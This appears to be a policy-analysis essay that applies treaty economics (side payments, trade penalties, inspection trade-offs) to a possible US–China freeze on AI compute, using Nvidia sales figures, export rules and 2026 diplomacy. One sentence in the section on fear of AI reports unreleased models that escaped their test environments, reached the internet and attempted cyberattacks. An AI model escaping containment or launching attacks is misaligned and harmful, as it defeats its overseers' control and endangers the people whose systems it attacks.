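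Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that payments alone have "virtually no effect" on how much cooperation states can sustain when the payments must also be self-enforcing. He thinks the ozone treaty's payments changed the task from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere. Rich countries have paid for such cuts through the Multilateral Fund since 1991, though its latest budget fell well short of the estimated need.

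### States that exaggerate their costs

Donors also need to know how much restraint costs each state. Suppose two states are outside the treaty, with costs of 4.5 and 2.5. After counting their own benefit of 1, they need payments of 3.5 and 1.5. The second state can claim that its cost is also 4.5. Economists call this problem adverse selection. An offer generous enough for the high-cost state also attracts a low-cost state that overstates its cost.

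If the other eight states pay, each additional state's restraint is worth 8 to them. Paying both states 3.5 each costs 7 and brings benefits of 16, a net gain of 9. Offering each only 1.5 brings in just the low-cost state, for a net gain of 6.5. The eight therefore do better by offering 3.5, even though the low-cost state would accept 1.5.

If only four states pay, each restraint is worth 4 to them. Paying both states 3.5 each leaves the four with a net gain of 1. Offering 1.5 leaves them with 2.5, because only the low-cost state accepts. They therefore choose the smaller offer and lose the high-cost state's restraint, which would have cost 4.5 and been worth 10 to all ten states together.

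Kerr (1995), in *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, shows how donors can limit the problem by offering a choice of contracts, with smaller payments for smaller cuts. In the example, the high-cost state could make half the cut for 1.75. The low-cost state would then gain only 1 by pretending to have high costs, instead of 2, so donors could pay it less to reveal its true costs. But the high-cost state would cut less than is worthwhile.

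In Kerr's model, agreements work better when states sign before anyone knows the costs, because a state cannot exaggerate a cost it has not yet discovered. The ozone treaty partly followed this order. In 1990 developing countries knew little about their use of CFCs, and in its first years the Fund spent much of its money helping them find out. Kerr also treats their acceptance of later limits as a kind of entry fee. A cash fee would have been hard to defend, since poor countries would have had to pay rich ones in return for uncertain payments later.

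### How trade penalties create a tipping point

Suppose instead that trade between members and outsiders stops, and that a state loses 0.8 for each state on the other side of the line. Every member must restrain, however many others there are. If *k* other states are already in, a state that joins has *k* + 1 restraints to benefit from, pays 4.5 and loses trade with the 9 − *k* states still outside. If it stays out, it benefits from *k* restraints and loses trade with *k* members. Joining is better when:

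(*k* + 1) − 4.5 − 0.8(9 − *k*) > *k* − 0.8*k*

Taking *k* from both sides and collecting the terms gives 1.6*k* > 10.7, so *k* must be more than 6.69. A state therefore joins once seven others are in:

| Other states already in | Result if it joins | Result if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.7 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 1.8 |

After the eighth state joins, the ninth and tenth gain even more by following. Below that point, members want to leave, and the treaty unravels. Barrett compares this to a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what most others are doing.

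A rule on entry into force can get the ten states past the tipping point. If the treaty starts only when eight have ratified, no state risks cutting itself off from most of its trade by joining when few others have. Each of the eight would gain 1.9, compared with nothing if the treaty never started, and the last two would then join. The Montreal Protocol's threshold of eleven ratifications worked in a similar way.

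Once every state has joined, the penalty costs nothing, because there are no outsiders left to stop trading with. But the threat has to be believable while some states are still outside. With eight members and two outsiders, each member loses 1.6 in trade and may be tempted to go on trading. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the ozone treaty's threat to ban trade was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out, since production would otherwise have moved to outsiders. He doubts that broad trade bans would work as well for climate, because harsher punishments are usually less credible and could start a trade war.

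He contrasts enforcement at the World Trade Organization with enforcement under the Kyoto Protocol. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, which the World Trade Organization ruled illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in presidential elections, and George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Under Kyoto, a country that exceeded its emissions limit would have had to make up the excess plus 30 per cent in the next period. But the country could cancel out this penalty by negotiating a looser limit for that period.

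The size of the trade loss matters too. When nine states are in, the last state's net cost of joining is about 3.5, so it is better off outside if the penalty is below 0.39 per partner. A large country with a big home market may lose less than its smaller neighbours. If it loses 0.3 per partner, the penalty comes to 2.7, and a payment of 0.8 would cover the rest of its cost. This may be close to what happened with China and India. Kerr writes that trade sanctions and diplomatic pressure could not have brought them in without some transfer of money or technology.

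### How a modest limit can lead to a strict one

In these calculations, states make each decision only once. Dugoua's learning model, in which each cut makes the next one cheaper, adds a second round of decisions.

Suppose there are two possible limits, each worth 1 to every state. The first costs 1.2 and the second 4.5. No state accepts even the first limit alone, but a trade loss of only 0.03 per partner keeps the tenth state in, because nine times 0.03 is more than the 0.2 it would save by leaving. If each state's work on the first limit makes the second 15 per cent cheaper, the second limit's cost after ten states have complied is:

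4.5 × 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

This is less than 1, so learning has led every state to accept the second limit without any penalty, although that limit previously needed strong enforcement.

If each state's work cuts the cost by only 5 per cent, it falls to about 2.7, and without penalties only three states would form a stable group. The argument therefore depends on how quickly costs fall. Dugoua's patent counts support only the first step of the argument, that a binding limit encourages invention.

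Learning also depends on firms expecting the treaty to last. The 1987 limits were modest enough to look achievable, but the threat of trade bans made them credible, and firms knew that their competitors faced the same rules. Dugoua claims only that governments and firms expected the first limit to become affordable, not that it was cheap.

### When inspections help an attacker

Free riding is less of a problem in a treaty between two rivals, because neither can rely on a third state to restrain the other. The bigger problem is secret cheating. Inspections are the obvious remedy, but states often refuse them, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Like war, an arms race is expensive, and both sides could save the money by agreeing in advance on the balance of power it would produce.

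In their model, one state may arm in secret while its rival watches for signs of it. A deal must make cheating a bad bet. With the discount for delay left out, their condition is:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, *τ* is the chance that the rival detects it if it has not yet succeeded, *G* is what the cheater gains from success, *k* is the cost of the attempt, and *S* is the most the cheater can lose if the deal ends. (This *S* is unrelated to the side payments in the opening section's inequality.) The left side is the expected loss from exposure, since a finished weapon cannot be kept secret. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

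In an invented example, let *S* be 20, *G* 50 and *k* 2. If the programme has a 20 per cent chance of success, the rival needs a 25 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 30 per cent, the rival needs a 50 per cent chance of detection, and at 40 per cent it needs 83 per cent. A rival therefore has to monitor a state more closely if that state can arm quickly.

Satellites and spies may be enough to verify a deal. If they are not, the state must let inspectors in. An inspector looking for banned missiles at a base also learns where its defences are weak. If that knowledge makes attacking more attractive to the rival than keeping the deal, the rival cannot credibly promise not to attack, so the state refuses inspections. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. A deal that relies on inspections is possible only if some level of access can catch cheating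 without inviting attack. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm.

Iraq is their clearest example. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while secretly helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. Inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the Special Security Office. He lived in the palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Office had hidden the weapons programmes and ran his bodyguard. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of these sites. American officials concluded that it had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

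The trade-off is milder when the limited item is large, slow to make and kept apart from other secrets. A few big plants that produce material for nuclear weapons are easier to inspect than the many military bases where a state could assemble that material into bombs. Civilian uses make inspection harder, because inspectors have to tell permitted work from banned work. They also give states more to lose from a limit, because states want to curb military competition while keeping the technology's civilian benefits. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this dilemma.

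### Leads that cannot be recovered

A freeze is easier to accept if the honest side can catch up after the other cheats. Suppose the rival in the same example could soon match the cheater's new weapon, so that the cheater's lead is worth 25 instead of 50. With a 40 per cent chance of success, the temptation to cheat falls from 18 to 8. The expected loss from the finished weapon being discovered is also 8, so the deal holds without any other means of detection. When the lead was worth 50, the deal needed an 83 per cent chance of such detection.

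The threat of retaliation is weaker when cheating can produce a permanent lead, because the cheater can win before the rival has time to respond. The rival must therefore catch cheating early, which requires more intrusive inspections. A state that is behind when the freeze begins may also worry that it is giving up its only chance to catch up, as Pakistan does about fissile material.

Coe and Vaynman argue that states can agree to limit even a decisive weapon if monitoring is perfect and reveals nothing except whether each side is complying. The honest state would see cheating at once and could respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. I think this is too optimistic, because it assumes that a freeze does not weaken a state's ability to respond. Without orders, shipyards close and designers move to other work. The armour and shipbuilding firms of the 1920s lost business under the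 Washington treaty, and a firm cannot rebuild lost capacity in the few months early warning might provide.

### How the models fare against the record

Barrett's model explains why rules on membership mattered so much in the commercial cases. Tin producers that stayed outside the export limits gained from the higher price and took customers from members. Fur seal hunting involved only four states, which made it easier to include them all. The ozone treaty used trade bans and payments to bring in nearly every country.

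The model fits the United States less well. By the EPA's figures, the country had ample reason to limit CFCs on its own, but it left the more expensive uses unregulated before the treaty. The model treats the country as a single player with one set of gains, which leaves out the firms that bore the cost and lobbied against limits.

Coe and Vaynman's theory fits several arms negotiations. Between the wars, governments limited battleships, which spies could easily see under construction. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, for which they would have needed inspections. The British Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspections might expose stocks of war material that had fallen to "a dangerously low level". The United States and the Soviet Union tried to freeze missile numbers in 1964 and failed. They succeeded in 1972, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites.

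In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept the same access to its own factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed much narrower inspections. American negotiators had devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a plant was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

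These cases are successes for the theory, but Coe and Vaynman chose them. They point out that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. That shows how large the races were, but not how often the trade-off prevented an agreement. Military officers can also use secrecy as an excuse. In the 1980s Soviet leaders concluded that their generals resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

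Neither model explains well why Japan left the naval limits. Battleships were as easy to spot in the early 1930s as they had been in 1922, but officers who rejected the ratio had taken control of the navy.

Coe and Vaynman acknowledge rival explanations based on domestic politics and on leaders' beliefs about nuclear superiority. They reply that even a leader who wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through a treaty, and that domestic critics are powerful mainly because the trade-off keeps inspections too weak to satisfy them. This doesn't seem to fit Japan, where officers opposed the ratio itself, not inspections.

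*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served disarmament, stability and military advantage together. Its example is the 1972 treaty on missile defences, whose supporters did not need to agree on what it was for. The models give each state a single set of goals, so they leave out coalitions of people who support a treaty for different reasons.

They also explain little about how states divide the gains. Ten identical states have no reason to argue over shares, but real states do. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a tension the economist Thomas Schelling identified between shared benefits and each side's wish for the best possible deal for itself. If a treaty would save two rivals a total of 20, a split of 15 and 5 leaves both better off, but the one offered 5 may hold out for 10 and end up with nothing.

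Barrett thinks dividing the gains from a treaty is usually easier than enforcing it, because side payments can adjust the shares. That is plausible for refrigerants but less so for weapons, because the shares determine which side is stronger. More than a decade after the Washington conference, Japan's navy was still arguing over whether it should have 60 or 70 per cent of American strength, a dispute that money would not have settled.

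## AI compute: what a freeze would cost and whether substitutes exist

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI accelerators, so its sales are a reasonable first measure of what a compute cap would limit. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue, 110 per cent more than a year earlier. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

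### The size of the market

The table compares a year of sales at that rate with the navy and the chemicals that earlier treaties limited. It uses rough figures for national and world income: ¥15 billion for Japan in 1921, $4.6 trillion for the United States in 1986, and $32 trillion for the United States and $120 trillion for the world in 2026. The CFC figure assumes that DuPont, with about half the American market, earned 2.2 per cent of its $27 billion revenue from CFCs.

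| Spending | Yearly amount | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's naval budget, 1921 | ¥484 million | About 3% of Japan's |
| American CFC sales, 1986 | About $1.2 billion | About 0.03% of America's |
| Hyperscalers' purchases from Nvidia, late 2026 | $240 billion | About 0.75% of America's |
| All Nvidia data-centre sales, late 2026 | $430 billion | About 0.4% of the world's |

As a share of the economy, the hyperscalers' purchases are more than twenty times as large as the American CFC market was, and about a quarter as large as Japan's naval budget. These comparisons are rough. The naval budget paid for crews and fuel as well as ships, and some of the hyperscalers' purchases go outside the United States. Nvidia's sales exclude buildings, power supplies and rival chips, such as those Google designs. The CFC figure excludes the refrigerators and air conditioners that needed CFCs, and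 that equipment was worth far more than the chemicals.

The AI market is also growing much faster than Japan's naval budget did. That budget grew about sixfold in six years, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in one year.

The revenue of AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would show what customers pay for the results, but the figures are less reliable than Nvidia's. Many are unaudited run rates, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a company's monthly revenue climbs steadily from $1 billion to $3 billion over a year, its run rate at the end is $36 billion, though it took in only about $24 billion. Nvidia's quarterly figures are unaudited too, but auditors check its annual accounts.

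Jason Furman, an economist who advised Barack Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was about 4 per cent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of GDP growth. A freeze would not necessarily have reduced growth by that much. Furman thought that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and that other industries might have made up about half of the difference. Many of the chips are also imported, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP.

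### What a freeze would stop

According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. After one year, a freeze would leave the world with 30 per cent of the capacity it would have had if that trend had continued, and after two years, 9 per cent.

The trend may not last, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. But Nvidia has already committed to part of the growth. Its agreements to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity came to $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion six months earlier. That is about 1.2 per cent of American national income, whereas the $330 million that the United States had spent on its unfinished warships by 1921 was less than half a per cent of national income at the time. However, Nvidia has not yet paid most of the money,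 and its suppliers could sell some of the goods to other customers.

### Who would bear the cost

Chip makers would lose the most from a freeze. Data-centre products bring in about 93 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, so it is far more exposed to a freeze than DuPont was to limits on CFCs. DuPont could also expect to sell the chemicals that replaced CFCs, while Nvidia has no substitute product to sell. Nvidia's net profit for the quarter was $65.3 billion, or 56 per cent of sales, so it has plenty of money to spend on opposing a limit.

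How much of the loss reached Nvidia's suppliers would depend on their contracts. Nvidia expected to meet $69 billion of its commitments by late January 2027 and $203 billion in the following financial year, and it attributed the latest increase in commitments mainly to multi-year contracts for memory. If it had to honour them after a freeze, its shareholders would pay for memory that nobody could install in new accelerators. If it could cancel, the loss would fall on memory makers, most of them in South Korea, and on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. South Korea and Taiwan could therefore lose heavily from an agreement that the United States and China had negotiated without them.

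Cloud companies might gain. They own much of the existing stock, and a freeze would make it scarce. Suppose a company rents out a million accelerators at $2 an hour, and a freeze pushes the price to $5. If the chips are always in use, the company earns an extra:

$3 × 8,760 hours × 1,000,000 ≈ $26 billion a year

Its customers pay that money, so it is a transfer, not a saving. A government could tax it, or sell the right to own accelerators. Without such a tax, the companies with the most chips when the freeze began would profit, and those that had planned to catch up would be shut out.

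A freeze would hurt customers mostly through higher prices and services that are never offered. Each customer would lose less than Nvidia and would find it harder to organise. But the group of large buyers is widening. Nvidia's sales to smaller cloud companies, industry and other enterprises rose 195 per cent in a year, against 71 per cent for hyperscalers. The first group's share of data-centre sales grew from about 31 to 44 per cent. As more firms own accelerators, more have a reason to oppose a cap, and inspectors have more places to check.

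Among states, the United States has the most income at stake, because Nvidia and the largest cloud companies are American. It has already given up some of that income. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter and assumes no revenue from data-centre computing products sold to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). A treaty that kept such chips out of China would therefore not reduce that forecast, and the loss from a freeze would come from chips Nvidia expects to sell elsewhere.

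### Substitutes that bring the danger back

Replacing CFC-12 with HFC-134a kept car air conditioners working without depleting the ozone layer. Compute is different because the useful capability is often also the dangerous one. A model that is better at finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. If a developer found a way to build that model with a quarter of the chips, it would restore both the benefit and the danger that a cap had removed.

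In the opening section's inequality, a harmless substitute lowers the cost of joining, C, and leaves the harm averted, H, unchanged. A substitute that restores the dangerous capability lowers both. Suppose a limit would cost a country 100 and prevent harm worth 60, and that a substitute then recovers 70 per cent of what the country had lost:

| Case | Harm averted (H) | Net cost (C) | H minus C |
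|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| Substitute without the harm | 60 | 30 | +30 |
| Substitute that restores the harm as well | 18 | 30 | −12 |

With the second kind of substitute, the harm averted stays at 60 per cent of the cost however good the substitute becomes, so improving the substitute cannot by itself make joining worthwhile. The gap between cost and harm averted shrinks from 40 to 12, so a smaller payment or penalty would close it, but the treaty would then prevent less than a third of the harm.

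The example assumes that danger rises in proportion to capability. If danger begins only above some level of capability, a cap may keep developers below it for a while even as substitutes improve.

Better algorithms are the most important substitute for compute. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which also published Emberson's estimate, estimated that the compute needed for language models to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The plausible range was five to fourteen months. At the eight-month pace, a developer with a fixed set of chips could do after two years what would once have taken eight times as many chips. Across the plausible range, that multiple runs from about three to 28.

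If the number of chips also kept growing on trend, the developer would have 10.9 times the chips and use each one eight times as efficiently, for an 87-fold gain. A freeze would reduce that to eightfold, slowing the growth of capability without stopping it. Developers also use compute to test new algorithms, so a freeze would probably slow that research too, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

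The other substitutes differ in how much danger they bring back:

| Substitute | Does it restore the useful output? | Does it restore the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Largely | Largely |
| Faster accelerators | Yes, if the cap counts only chips | Yes |
| Graphics cards and ordinary processors | Partly, at a higher cost | Partly |
| Small, specialised models | For routine tasks such as transcription | Mostly not |
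| Human labour | Slowly, and at a higher cost | Mostly not |

Human labour and small models are the closest equivalents to a harmless refrigerant. A firm that cannot get more compute can still hire a translator or a programmer. If a task costs $20 in compute and $200 in wages, a freeze costs the firm an extra $180 each time it has to use a person, and most of that money goes to workers. Existing chips would keep running, so people would have to take over only the additional work. But the supply of skilled workers grows slowly, and small models are least useful for the difficult tasks for which customers want the best models.

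Whether a substitute that restores capability defeats a cap also depends on why states signed it. If they wanted to stop a rival from pulling ahead, a better algorithm that both sides know about leaves their relative positions unchanged, but a secret one would change them, and photographs would not reveal it. If they wanted time to prepare for more capable systems, limiting the gain to eightfold instead of 87-fold might be worthwhile. If they wanted to keep some capability from ever existing, a cap on hardware alone would eventually fail.

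### Limiting only training, or only the largest clusters

Supporters of a compute cap can reply that it does not need to cover every use. Developers need a large number of linked chips for weeks or months to train a model, but they can run it for customers on many smaller groups of chips. A cap on the compute used in a single training run, or on the size of the largest clusters, could slow the creation of more capable models while hospitals, banks and translators kept using existing ones. The cost would fall on a few developers, and most of the commercial value would survive.

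American regulators already try to separate uses in this way. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, because they "do not pose the same national security threat".

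But the same rule treats "training or running of advanced SI models" as a danger. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which an executive order has substituted for "AI" in American regulations.) A cap on training alone would not limit running, which can also add to a model's abilities. Many current systems give better answers when they spend more compute on each question, and a developer can train one model on another's answers. A state with an already dangerous model could also run more copies of it.

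A training cap would also become less restrictive as algorithms improved. At the estimated rate of progress, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 35 per cent of its starting value after one year and 12.5 per cent after two to keep capabilities level. Members of the ozone treaty could cut CFCs faster because substitutes had improved, whereas better algorithms would make deeper compute cuts necessary without making them easier for developers to accept.

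Enforcement would be harder too. The same accelerators can train a model one day and serve customers the next, so inspectors would have to know what each cluster was doing as well as its size. Limiting cluster size would avoid some of that work, but developers may be able to train one model across several linked sites.

### Counting chips or counting performance

Negotiators have to decide what a cap counts. If it allows a million accelerators and the next generation is four times as fast, owners can quadruple their compute without exceeding it. The 1972 missile freeze had the same gap because it counted launchers, not warheads. A cap on total chip performance would close this gap, much as weighting by ozone-depletion potential did for CFCs.

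The United States already has a suitable unit, called total processing performance (TPP). It came in with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the first American chip controls of October 2022. The formula is:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

The operations are the multiplications and additions that make up most of AI's arithmetic, and the speed is the chip's theoretical peak. The second term is there because chips can work faster on less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or about 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give the same score:

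990 × 16 = 1,980 × 8 = 15,840

The controls first used TPP to decide which chips to restrict. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the main threshold as 4,800, with a lower one of 1,600 for chips that also meet a condition on performance per square millimetre of silicon. That condition stops buyers from replacing one large chip with several small, dense ones.

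Chipmakers can respond to a per-chip threshold by designing chips that fall just below it. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia sold a graphics card in China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700. If a treaty counted only chips above 4,800, a country could acquire a million of these cards, with a combined TPP equal to nearly 300,000 H100s, and report none of them.

The November 2026 rule adds up performance across chips. The "significant" volume of computing power that triggers the licence requirement is 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule. Dividing by the H100's score gives the equivalent number of chips:

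12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758

UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* reports a similar TechCrunch estimate of about 750 chips. With chips four times as fast, a data centre would reach the threshold with about 189 of them. If the limit had been set at 758 chips instead, the data centre could have had 48 million TPP.

The rule also sums performance across "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share work as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two buildings. But a customer could rent 11 million TPP from each of ten unconnected providers, for a total of 110 million, while each provider stayed below the threshold. The bureau can respond by telling a particular supplier that it needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced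 Computing* (2026).

The rule is one government's condition for supplying certain customers, and it does not cap the world's chips or America's own. It shows that officials can write a performance total into law, but not yet that anyone can measure that total reliably, because the rule took effect only on 19 November 2026 and relies on exporters and data centres to investigate their customers.

An earlier rule, published on 15 January 2026, combined several measures (Federal Register, 2026). It lets officials consider licences case by case for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000. It also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers. Counting units works there because the ratio compares shipments of the same product.

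The January rule also limits memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, to 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP does not measure memory, which often determines how quickly a chip can run a large model. Nvidia's H200 has almost the same TPP as the H100 but reads its memory about 40 per cent faster. A treaty that counted only TPP would encourage designers to improve chips in other ways. To guard against false declarations, the rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test a sample from each batch. A treaty could use the same method, though a rival would probably not accept a laboratory that one party controlled.

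### Old chips and unfinished data centres

Accelerators wear out and become uneconomic much sooner than ships. Cloud companies generally depreciate servers over five or six years, although the machines may run for longer. If a freeze banned replacements, the stock would shrink each year and the freeze would become an unscheduled phase-down. The parties would need rules like the naval treaty's replacement tables.

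The timing would be awkward because most AI chips are new. With capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70 per cent of the stock at any moment is less than a year old. The next table is based on the assumptions that growth was steady before the freeze, that owners replace each chip when it is five years old, and that the new chips are four times as fast. The stock at the start of the freeze is set to 1.

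| Year of the freeze | Share of original capacity replaced | Compute if the cap counts chips | Compute if the cap counts TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.03 | 1 |
| 2 | 2% | 1.08 | 1 |
| 3 | 6% | 1.28 | 1 |
| 4 | 21% | 1.91 | 1 |
| 5 | 70% | 4.00 | 1 |

Chip makers would have almost no orders for three years and then a rush in the fifth, by which time some of their factories and engineers might have moved to other work. Under a cap on the number of chips, owners would have good reason to replace their whole stock early and all at once, because each new chip would have four times the compute of the one it replaced. A minimum age for replacement would slow this, but a cap on TPP would remove the incentive.

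Under a TPP cap, an owner who wanted one new chip would have to retire four old ones. Some owners would, because newer chips usually use less electricity for the same work. These swaps would give manufacturers a few sales without raising the combined TPP.

States would also need a way to verify that retired chips were no longer in use. The naval powers had to sink or break up their surplus ships, which were too big to hide. An accelerator is small enough to carry, and its owner could sell it to a state outside the treaty. Inspectors would probably need to see each retired chip destroyed and check its serial number to confirm that it was the right one.

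A compute freeze would have to deal with unfinished data centres, just as earlier treaties had to deal with half-built battleships and with the CFC plants that the ozone treaty let the Soviet Union finish. A company could fill a building that has a power connection with ordinary servers, much as the naval powers turned battlecruiser hulls into aircraft carriers. Accelerators already on order are harder to put to other uses.

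Exempting those orders could undo the freeze. Nvidia expects to spend 28 to 29 per cent of its revenue on making its products. If all $390 billion of its commitments went into chips and systems at that ratio, the finished products would sell for about $1.4 trillion, more than three years of data-centre sales at the October rate. This is an upper estimate, because some of the money may pay for factory capacity that Nvidia reserves but never uses. But if the trend held, exempting even one year's deliveries would let the world's stock of AI compute more than triple.

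The November rule makes much smaller allowances for work in progress. Some shipments already in transit have 30 days, and data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence. According to the National Law Review, chips in a foreign data centre can also need a new authorisation if the operator starts using them for a restricted customer. A government can more easily impose such short deadlines on exporters than accept them for its own industry.

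The parties would also have to agree on a baseline date. Companies that expected a compute cap would have a reason to take delivery early, as buyers of HFCs may have done. Even without a rush, a baseline set six months after talks began would be about 80 per cent higher than one set on the first day.

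## AI compute: threat, payments and penalties in the diplomatic record

By late November 2026 neither the United States nor China had announced talks on limiting chips or training, so no negotiator has yet had to choose a baseline date. But the two governments have begun discussing AI risks, and analysts outside government have drafted treaties. The governments' statements and the analysts' drafts give some idea of how much harm each side thinks a limit would prevent, what payments anyone has suggested, and what a state would lose by refusing.

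### Fear of AI and fear of losing

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three leading American AI developers, called for slower development of the most capable models. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) links these calls to several incidents in which unreleased models escaped their closed test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks.

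The calls for a slowdown began on 12 September with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Trump rejected the idea that weekend, saying America must stay ahead of China. Xi Jinping was in New Delhi at a summit of the BRICS emerging economies, promoting a China-led network for open-source AI. Hsiao adds that Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable.

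At the November summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, Trump said that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If Bessent is right, an agreement that gave up the lead would make Americans less safe.

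Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). After the leaders' September meeting, Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke of jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI, as The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports. Chinese state media and commentators have claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reports. Neither government has named a limit it would accept.

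Both governments therefore acknowledge the danger, but most of their actions concern competition. A freeze is still possible, since the naval powers agreed to one in 1922 although they too feared each other more than they feared battleships. But their fleets were straining their budgets, whereas AI chips earn money for the companies that own them and tax revenue for governments. Finance ministers therefore have little reason to want fewer chips.

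The technology itself frightens many researchers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey of people who publish at the main AI conferences. In it, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They also cite a 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. (Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people at every kind of mental work.)

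Public opinion is harder to judge. Finke finds support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain, where polls exist, but notes that there is little data for most countries. Even where support is clear, people who favour limiting AI in principle may not accept the higher prices that a limit would bring.

Some politicians want to go further than their governments. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. Democrats were about to gain power in both houses of Congress, but that may not help a treaty, because according to GZERO Media their gains will strengthen the case for tougher chip controls on China.

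### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would hold the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency before Xi's visit to Washington. Xi's visit ended with an agreement on regular talks about the "risks and benefits" of AI and on a channel for reporting serious incidents.

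The two governments published nearly identical texts, but the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls them an "AI Dialogue" (as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). More importantly, neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

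The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep people in command of them. Six days later the US government restricted the supply of advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised closer cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, and that neither side's first statement gave even a start date for tariff cuts they had already negotiated.

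The one new commitment came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved". VOA found no mention of this in any written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Neither country has announced plans to let machines start wars, so the promise requires them to give up almost nothing. Downs and colleagues warned against treating this kind of shallow agreement as proof that states will accept sacrifices.

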